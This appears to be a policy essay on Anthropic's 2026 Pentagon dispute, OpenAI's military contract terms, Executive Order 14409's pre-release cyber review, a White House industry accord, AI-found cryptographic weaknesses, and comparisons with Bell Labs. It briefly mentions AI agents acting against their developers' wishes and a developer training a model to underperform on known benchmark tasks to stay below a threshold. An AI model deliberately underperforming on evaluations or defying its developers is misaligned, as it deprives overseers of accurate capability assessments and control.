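In March, Claude Gov was the only model running on classified networks, according to TheZvi. xAI and OpenAI had signed agreements, but their models were not ready, so the military kept using Claude for a time. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, "despite Hegseth's ban". Hegseth's order, however, required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

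AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic* lists the firms that then signed agreements for classified work: SpaceX (which had bought xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven software, which the armed forces use in operations, had switched from Claude months earlier.

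Michael said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so and gave no measurements. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. That is a more convincing reason for the change than the product comparison, because a customer with one supplier has little choice when the supplier refuses a contract term.

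Civilian agencies could still buy from Anthropic, because Lin's rulings had removed the legal basis for Trump's government-wide ban and the D.C. Circuit's decision covered only defence systems and contracts. On 27 October, while the Pentagon still classed it as a security risk, Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Business Today reports that federal, state, local and tribal bodies will get a 40 per cent discount and pay according to use, with no minimum. The agreement includes sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic says about 500 government organisations now use Claude, a figure that nobody has independently verified.

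### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also claims that OpenAI's contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's did. The contract wording that OpenAI has published is narrower than the company's summary of its three "red lines".

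| Use | OpenAI's summary | Published contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons" (in law, mainly citizens and permanent residents) or US nationals, consistent with applicable law and including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
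| High-stakes automated decisions | No use | No such decisions where the same rules require a human to approve them |

OpenAI added most of the surveillance wording on 2 March, after criticism of the original text. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the models.

OpenAI's contract differs from Anthropic's position mainly in its wording on weapons. Anthropic wanted to forbid lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause forbids it only where some rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that nothing in the published text would stop the department from changing its policies later. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". In the published wording, however, only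 the directive on autonomous weapons is dated, 25 January 2023. The full contract may say more, but The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets.

OpenAI's technical protections are stronger than its wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, so they are hard to build into a weapon that must act without a connection. The company also runs and updates its own safety software, including programs that check how people use the model, and its staff with security clearances take part in the work. Anthropic had no comparable view of what the department did with Claude Gov.

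This makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to follow. Michael had warned in his memorandum against a supplier that could change a model's behaviour during operations, and OpenAI's arrangement gives it more power to do that than Anthropic had. The important difference seems to be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. Michael praised the September ruling, saying that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

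OpenAI repeated its three limits in a statement of national security principles on 8 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes it as saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The company also backed legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Zier, who leads its national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense. Her experience may help OpenAI negotiate firmer terms, but it gives critics a reason to doubt that the company is independent of its customer.

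Dozens of scientists and researchers at rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* by Protect Democracy, whose lawyers filed the brief. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, was sceptical of both companies. She told The Intercept that they had announced firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The contracts use that phrase, but it can cover a supply drone as well as a weapon, so it does not by itself prove that a company broke its promise.

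### Cleared staff and foreign researchers

AI companies obtain clearances through the system that defence firms have used since the 1950s. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the company's two restrictions were already part of the terms. OpenAI says engineers with clearances work alongside the military and safety researchers with clearances follow the work, but it does not say how many there are.

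Federal rules normally reserve security clearances for US citizens. A contractor can request a limited authorisation for a foreign national with rare skills, but it does not cover Top Secret information. This affects AI companies because they recruit researchers from many countries. A foreign specialist in model safety can study a company's commercial models but ordinarily cannot study how they behave on a classified network. The foreign physicists at Bell Labs faced a similar barrier, but it is a particular problem for AI companies because they want their own experts to check that the customer keeps to the agreed limits.

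When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether American forces had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. A cleared engineer at OpenAI might be able to answer such a question about OpenAI's models, but secrecy law would bar him from telling colleagues without clearance.

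## Government review of AI models before release, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own to limit access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that offered developers voluntary pre-release review. In a pre-release review, a company shows a product to the government before the public sees it, whether or not the government can stop the release.

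A model that finds software flaws helps attackers sooner than defenders, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as he knows about it, while the software's maker has to write and test a fix and then get customers to install it. If defenders have the model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic's restriction was therefore a kind of staged disclosure. The head start lasts only until someone steals the model weights or another developer releases a model just as capable. In the meantime, organisations outside the chosen group get no help from the model, although attackers may threaten them just as much.

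### What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals first with defending computer systems. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a clearinghouse with industry that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA was also to help public bodies and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order therefore treats these models both as a danger and as something defenders need.

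Section 3, on review, gave the same three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which adopted the Data Encryption Standard when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, has only a consulting role.

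The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so a developer could take part and still put the model on sale soon after its partners received it. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which would have given testers more time but would have been expensive for companies that release a new model every few months.

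The government's role in choosing partners may matter more than the length of its access. Early access to a strong hacking model helps a bank or a software company find its own security flaws before its competitors can find theirs. The order says the choice should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but it has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government about a partner.

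The order also does not define "access". A company could let officials send questions to a model running on its own machines, or it could make the much larger concession of handing over a copy of the weights. The order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But it says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose model leaked from an agency would need to rely on a contract or another law.

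Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. The government can therefore examine a model under the order but cannot use the order to block it. The clause governs only how section 3 is interpreted, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Officials can still use export controls and the terms of government contracts, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

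### The framework and the British testers

The agencies finished the framework by August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what kind of access the companies agreed to give or whether the final text kept to the limits in the order. The NSA reportedly wanted access to all models, not just covered ones. That would have spared developers from judging which models to submit, but the order provides for access only to models above the threshold.

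In June, three weeks after Trump signed the order, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's series, during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order depends on trust between the NSA and the developers, but the NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic, one of the leading developers, a security risk.

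In September, American officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The order does not mention foreign governments, but the request is consistent with its wording, since the institute could count as one of the "other trusted partners" that receive a model after the US government does.

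The security argument for the request is that fewer people would have the model while officials worked out how dangerous it was. But Britain is one of the closest American allies in this field. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence, as DiMolfetta reported. Delay can also reduce safety, because a second team of testers can find problems that the first one missed, but needs time before release to do so. The request had no evident legal force, and it is not clear whether either company agreed to it.

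### Whether the benchmark should be secret

A cyber benchmark scores a model on a set of tasks. A tester might put the model on an isolated network, ask it to break into one of the machines, and check whether it copies a hidden file. The order does not describe the tasks in the government's benchmark.

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Published test questions tend to end up in models' training data, and a model that had seen the answers would seem more capable than it was. A developer could also train a model to do badly on known tasks so that it stayed below the threshold. Some tasks may use unrepaired software flaws, or methods that the NSA uses against foreign systems, and publishing them would help attackers. A foreign intelligence service could use even a list of scores to work out which company's weights were most worth stealing.

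However, a score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. One such choice is how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a threshold, depending on how many attempts testers allow. Testers also have to decide what tools to give the model and whether to leave the company's safeguards on. If all of this is classified, independent researchers cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether testers apply it in the same way to every company.

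Developers must also plan a release without knowing whether the model will count as covered. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but classified results can go only to employees with clearances, which excludes most of the companies' foreign researchers.

The choice of the NSA makes secrecy harder to accept. The agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a use for models that hack well and a reason to want to see as many as possible. The Pentagon, its parent department, was fighting Anthropic in court while officials were designing the framework. A developer that suspected unfair treatment could not compare its score with a competitor's, and the order provides no appeal.

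The Data Encryption Standard is a useful precedent because it shows that secret evidence can be correct and still fail to reassure the people who have to rely on it. A Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering with the cipher and based its finding on a classified study. Suspicion lasted for more than a decade, even though the cipher's tables were sound.

The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the test tasks and some of the scores. They are much weaker for the testing rules and for the threshold, which the government could describe in words. Officials could also publish old tasks after replacing them, or let cleared experts outside the government check the results.

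### The White House accord

By September the companies were reporting more cases of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acting against their developers' wishes, and several chief executives had called for slower development. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

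The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as the developer intends, and to ensure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess them, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports.

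| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government agencies | The company, its outside auditor and its board |
| What they check | Cyber capabilities | Capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| When | Before the model goes to other partners | During training and deployment |
| Who learns the result | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's directors |
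| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The accord covers more dangers than the order and applies earlier, but none of its four layers lets the government examine the model. The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

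On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, gives the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December each company was to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. The companies would only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date. The auditors were to start work up to a month before the standards were due, so they might have little to judge the companies against at first.

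### Which cryptographic discoveries the government meant

The White House statement of 3 December also said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". It repeated an assessment that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA had issued jointly the day before. The joint statement said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the companies, the discoveries or the ciphers.

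A US official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers on lattice-based cryptography, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of the newspaper's story. The official declined to say which companies had made the discovery. Many readers had assumed that the agencies meant Anthropic, which had published the four papers on 30 November. Its researchers had produced them with an unreleased version of Claude.

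| | Anthropic's published work | The discoveries behind the NSA's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic, using an unreleased Claude model | AI companies that the government has not named |
| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new encryption standards | Some systems in current use, not named |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not stated |
| Did the government know first? | Yes | Yes |
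| Published details | Four papers, 30 November | None by 3 December |

Anthropic's result concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Both are meant to replace today's encryption and to resist attacks by quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two systems that now protect most internet traffic.

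Both depend on a problem about simultaneous equations. The owner of a key has a secret list of small numbers, s, and publishes a large table of numbers, A, together with

b = As + e (mod q)

where e is a list of small random errors and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. In ML-KEM, q is 3,329. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, every known method takes impossibly long. To keep the keys short, the two standards build the table from blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns, and one row of each block determines all the others. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice. Some of them have long worried that an attacker might find a shortcut in the pattern.

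According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one of the four papers describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Rumours had circulated for about two weeks by then, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Neither account mentions a government request to delay or change the papers, so the evidence suggests that Anthropic consulted the government but did not negotiate with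 it.

The NSA's advice supports the official's claim that its warning concerned something else. On 2 December the agency told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that resists quantum computers. It left the lattice standards unchanged, and it would be odd to hurry operators towards those standards in response to a discovery that weakened them.

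The guidance also contains a possible clue to what had changed. It told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for such networks, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. That combination would fit a discovery about 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much web traffic and many cryptocurrencies. An elliptic-curve system starts from a public point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times to reach a second public point. On a 256-bit curve, recovering the secret number from the two points takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published method.

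This is only an inference, because the guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened these methods, and the NSA may just have been enforcing an existing rule. Experts who spoke to the *Journal* also mentioned 256-bit elliptic curves, but they were not describing the secret discovery.

There is better evidence that somebody was holding back details. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and could not give all the details "yet", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report. Cloudflare, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle had just issued a joint statement supporting the government's guidance. Prince's "yet" suggests a delay rather than permanent secrecy. There is no public evidence of who asked for the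 delay, how long it will last, or whether any company had wanted to publish sooner.

The companies might have delayed publication even without pressure. The NSA said the companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" their findings. In computer security this usually means telling the people who can repair a flaw and giving them time to do so before publishing. With encryption, that can take many years. An order Trump signed in June gave agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect digital signatures, and until 2035 to complete the change.

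Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New software cannot protect a message that someone has already copied, so publishing a practical attack could expose years of old correspondence at once. But secrecy also leaves people who design or buy security systems unable to judge how urgent the problem is. On the same day, the NSA described "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems and joined a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is some years away, but the public cannot check. Foreign cryptographers may also have learned from the guidance where to look, much as the silence of American physicists alerted Flyorov in 1942.

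OpenAI has gone further than withholding results. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The instruction spares the company some difficult decisions about publication. It will not prevent the discoveries if other developers' models can make them, and the government and the designers of new ciphers could learn of weaknesses later as a result.

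## Bell Labs and frontier AI companies compared

Bell Labs had no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to avoid mathematics that might break encryption. Bell Labs researchers broke a military cipher machine on their own initiative and then asked the NSA whether to publish. AT&T most resembled the AI companies in June 1948, when it owned a militarily useful invention that it had paid for itself. They differ more on the other points in the table.

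| | AT&T and Bell Labs, 1948–56 | Frontier AI companies, 2024–26 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the research | Telephone customers, and from 1949 the armed services as well | Investors and paying customers | Well for 1948, less well afterwards |
| Weight of the military as a customer | Large in the transistor programme, small in AT&T's total revenue | Well under 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue | Only for the company as a whole |
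| Competition and antitrust | A near-monopoly that the government was suing | Several rivals selling similar products | Poorly |
| What is secret | Know-how that engineers had to teach | Weights that anyone can copy and run, and training methods | Poorly for weights, better for methods |
| What the company published anyway | The physics, the patents and, in stages, the manufacturing methods | Some research, but little about how it trains its best models | Poorly |
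| What the government could do if refused | Complain, withhold orders, keep a patent application secret, press the antitrust suit | Cancel contracts, declare the firm a supply-chain risk, impose export controls | Partly |

### Who paid

Mervin Kelly wrote in the Bell Laboratories Record (1958) that the transistor came from a small team doing basic research. AT&T paid for that team out of telephone revenue, and most of its customers could not choose another telephone company.

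Frontier models cost far more. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus warned that a training run can last months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had already raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. The share sale raised about $79 billion more.

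Private funding gives the AI companies much the same legal protection against classification that AT&T had, but their finances are less secure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The amount due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's latest rate. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a bad year, but it could not withstand a prolonged loss of customers.

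### The Pentagon's contract in numbers

Under its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic would earn only what the Pentagon ordered, at most an average of $100 million a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at the same rate. The contract's largest possible share of that is

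$100 million ÷ $67.8 billion ≈ 0.15 per cent

The contract's entire two-year ceiling equals little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. The contract mattered more when Anthropic signed it, because the company was much smaller. The table uses the earlier annual rates from Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report.

| Date | Anthropic's revenue, annual rate | $100 million as a share |
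|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1 billion | 10% |
| Late 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | 0.15% |

The contract Anthropic signed in July 2025 could have made the Pentagon a noticeable customer. By the time Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the contract was worth at most about 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

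The armed services paid for a much larger share of Bell Labs' transistor work, although the figure for the early 1950s is uncertain. Federal money covered nearly a quarter of the industry's semiconductor research in the late 1950s, so a quarter is a reasonable low estimate for Bell Labs a few years earlier, when few commercial customers wanted transistors. A half is a plausible high estimate.

These are shares of research spending, while the Anthropic figures are shares of revenue. Anthropic's costs allow a fairer comparison. Its third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. Even if research made up only a tenth of that, $100 million would cover about 1.4 per cent of the research spending. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's contract without cancelling any research, whereas Bell Labs would have had to cut its transistor programme or find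 much more money if the Signal Corps had withdrawn.

AT&T as a whole did not depend on transistor contracts either. Its revenue in 1955 was about $5.3 billion. That year the federal government bought $15 million of semiconductor devices from all manufacturers combined, less than 0.3 per cent of AT&T's revenue. AT&T's other military business was much larger, but the transistor contracts gave the armed services influence over one programme and very little over the company.

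The government's main leverage over both companies therefore came from outside the contracts. AT&T needed the goodwill of a government that was suing to break it up. Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That is at least 20 times what the Pentagon contract could have paid it that year, because the measures alarmed customers who had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Anthropic still considered this a risk when it sold its shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists the Pentagon among the dangers to the business, and *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that it warned of lost revenue and damage to its reputation.

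On the first day of trading, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's refusal in February, when it was much smaller, makes the promise more believable. Its voting rules also help, since the co-founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But these rules protect managers only from shareholders, and the government applied its pressure through customers.

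### Rivals and the antitrust suit

AT&T's near-monopoly gave it power as well as legal trouble. Truman personally wrote to its president about Sandia because few other companies combined research and manufacturing on that scale. The Pentagon has more choice among AI companies, and it found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms.

The government can still be worse off after replacing a supplier. In April, Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* argued that the Pentagon had cut itself off from the best available hacking model just as defenders needed it, and that it could not count on OpenAI to keep pace. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that Claude was replaceable for ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show the same for hacking,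 where a lead of a few months could matter.

Competition also gives AI companies a reason for secrecy that AT&T did not have. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Its methods for doing this would be among its most valuable secrets. AT&T was under pressure to share its inventions because the government's 1949 suit accused it of withholding patents. OpenAI and Anthropic face no comparable government suit.

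### A week's notice and a thirty-day window

In June 1948 Bell Labs gave the armed services a week's notice of the transistor. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before other trusted partners receive it. The extra time helps testers, but who sets the terms is a more important difference. Bell Labs fixed the date of its announcement and did not ask for the officers' verdict. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and a developer that takes part is asking government testers to look for dangers in its model and judge it.

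Bell Labs demonstrated the device to the officers but kept it. A government that tests an AI model capable of hacking, by contrast, has a working tool, which the NSA could use for its own operations unless the terms of access forbid it.

Neither arrangement let officials forbid a release, but a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary arrangement. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once many companies join, and that firms that stay out may face informal pressure. Bell Labs had felt similar pressure without any formal scheme, since it briefed the officers partly to avoid complaints.

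The White House had already put informal pressure on Anthropic that spring, asking it not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Officials seem to have worried about who might obtain the model and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and that Anthropic could have ignored the request. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The White House's approach resembles the NSA's dealings with IBM and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when officials got what they wanted without an order.

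The government soon used a formal power, an export control on Anthropic's models. In mid-June, about two weeks after Trump signed the voluntary order, the company's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the control, according to Fortune. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported that the government had lifted it by 1 July, after Anthropic added safeguards. Officials in 1948 could not have restricted the transistor this way after publication, because nobody could recall a journal article that laboratories around the world had read. A company that runs a model on its own machines can change it or cut off users at any time, so the government can still intervene after a release. This does not apply to a company that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot recall them either.

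### Commercial and military secrecy

Frontier AI companies withhold both model weights and training methods, and the transistor is a more useful comparison for the methods. Bell Labs had to teach its licensees how to make transistors, but an AI company can let a customer run its model by delivering only the weights. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), in May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Once the weights were on the laboratory's classified computer, which had no internet connection, Los Alamos could run the model without learning how OpenAI had trained it.

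Training methods are closer to transistor know-how, since they let a rival make its own competitive product instead of using a copy. AI companies rarely share them. Anews reports that, according to this year's AI Index from Stanford, developers reveal least about their strongest models and say little about how they trained them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions on AI policy, attributes the growing secrecy about new methods to commercial interests.

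Commercial secrecy differs from classification in who controls it. A company decides what to withhold, can publish or sell it at any time, and can usually only dismiss or sue an employee who discloses it. Government officials decide what to classify, and people with clearance face criminal penalties for disclosing it, even if their employer wants to publish. Bell Labs used commercial secrecy before it announced the transistor and military secrecy at its 1951 symposium.

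The AI companies lack the good reasons Bell Labs had for teaching its rivals. AT&T earned its money mainly from telephone service. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a rival that learned their training methods could take their customers. Patents also protected Bell Labs, because it could examine a competitor's transistor for infringement and demand a royalty. Outsiders can learn little from a finished AI model about how it was trained, so a patent on a training method would be hard to enforce.

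The military's interests have changed as well. *When Bell Labs hosted a symposium in 1951 about the transistors* (2019), a blog summary of *Crystal Fire*, notes that the services wanted both secrecy and several suppliers, which were hard to combine. Other companies needed Bell's methods before they could supply transistors. The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers that each developed their own methods, so it has little reason to object when they keep those methods secret.

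Commercial secrecy may spare officials from classifying AI research, because a training method that a company never publishes is already hidden from foreign governments unless somebody steals it. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that companies probably protect their methods less well than their weights. A company can also sell or publish its methods when that becomes profitable, as Bell Labs did in 1952.

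### The dispute over Cold War comparisons

The best-known argument for Cold War security at AI companies comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, would soon be "the United States' most important national defense secrets". He thought they deserved the same protection as the plans for a new bomber or missile submarine. As a precedent, he cited the debate among physicists before the Second World War, when some wanted to stop publishing on fission and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI development within a few years.

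In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, with long-term government contracts for leading AI and computing companies. Private firms would therefore have a role, as DuPont did in the original project when it built and ran Hanford.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts part of the comparison. It treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a better guide to AI than ordinary technologies, because AI could both make a country powerful and cause mass destruction. But it rejects a government race to build superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage and might sabotage the project. It also argues that a project of that size would be too conspicuous to hide. The history of fission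 supports this, since Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from the absence of fission research in the journals. The paper notes that companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own, which weakens the case for public money.

Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy could work at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier writing, summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would not stop the main ideas from leaking, so rivals would stay close behind. It also reports Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's view that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that international cooperation needs. The history of the transistor supports Ord on ideas, because Soviet engineers had a working device about a year after Bell Labs published, but supports him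 less on production, where the Soviet Union lagged for decades. AI methods may spread more like ideas, because a rival with enough computing power can try a new method without building a factory.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the Atomic Energy Act offers a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including work done outside the government, though any such scheme would have to be constitutional. Doubts about the Act's own reach over private research weaken that precedent.

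Government security could also seriously hinder the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of allied governments and companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which American security agencies would guard the computing centres. It warns that this would probably make it much harder to recruit and keep staff, and would slow research. Cold War companies reduced such problems by separating secret work from the rest, as AT&T did with Sandia. AI companies can do the same for work on classified networks, but not for their most capable models, which are both their main product and what the government would want to guard.

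Most writers who compare AI companies with Bell Labs focus on innovation. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) stresses how many new problems the telephone network gave its engineers. The blog essay *The Next Bell Labs* argues that no company is likely to dominate research as Bell did, because money and talent are now widely spread, but notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work across almost every scientific and commercial field. Such comparisons need care because Bell Labs did so many kinds of work that, according to *Invention & Technology*, it "can be cited in support of virtually any point".

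Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, uses a related precedent, the integrated circuit. Companies also invented it, but the military bought most of the early output for several years after 1960, whereas the Pentagon is not the main buyer of AI.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), an essay on the website of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, argues that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, so the companies may never earn a lasting profit. The essay proposes that the government turn them into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. Sandia is only a partial precedent, because the government created the laboratory and AT&T managed it without putting its own research at risk. The companies' failure also looks unlikely for now, since investors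 valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, although the price has since slipped.
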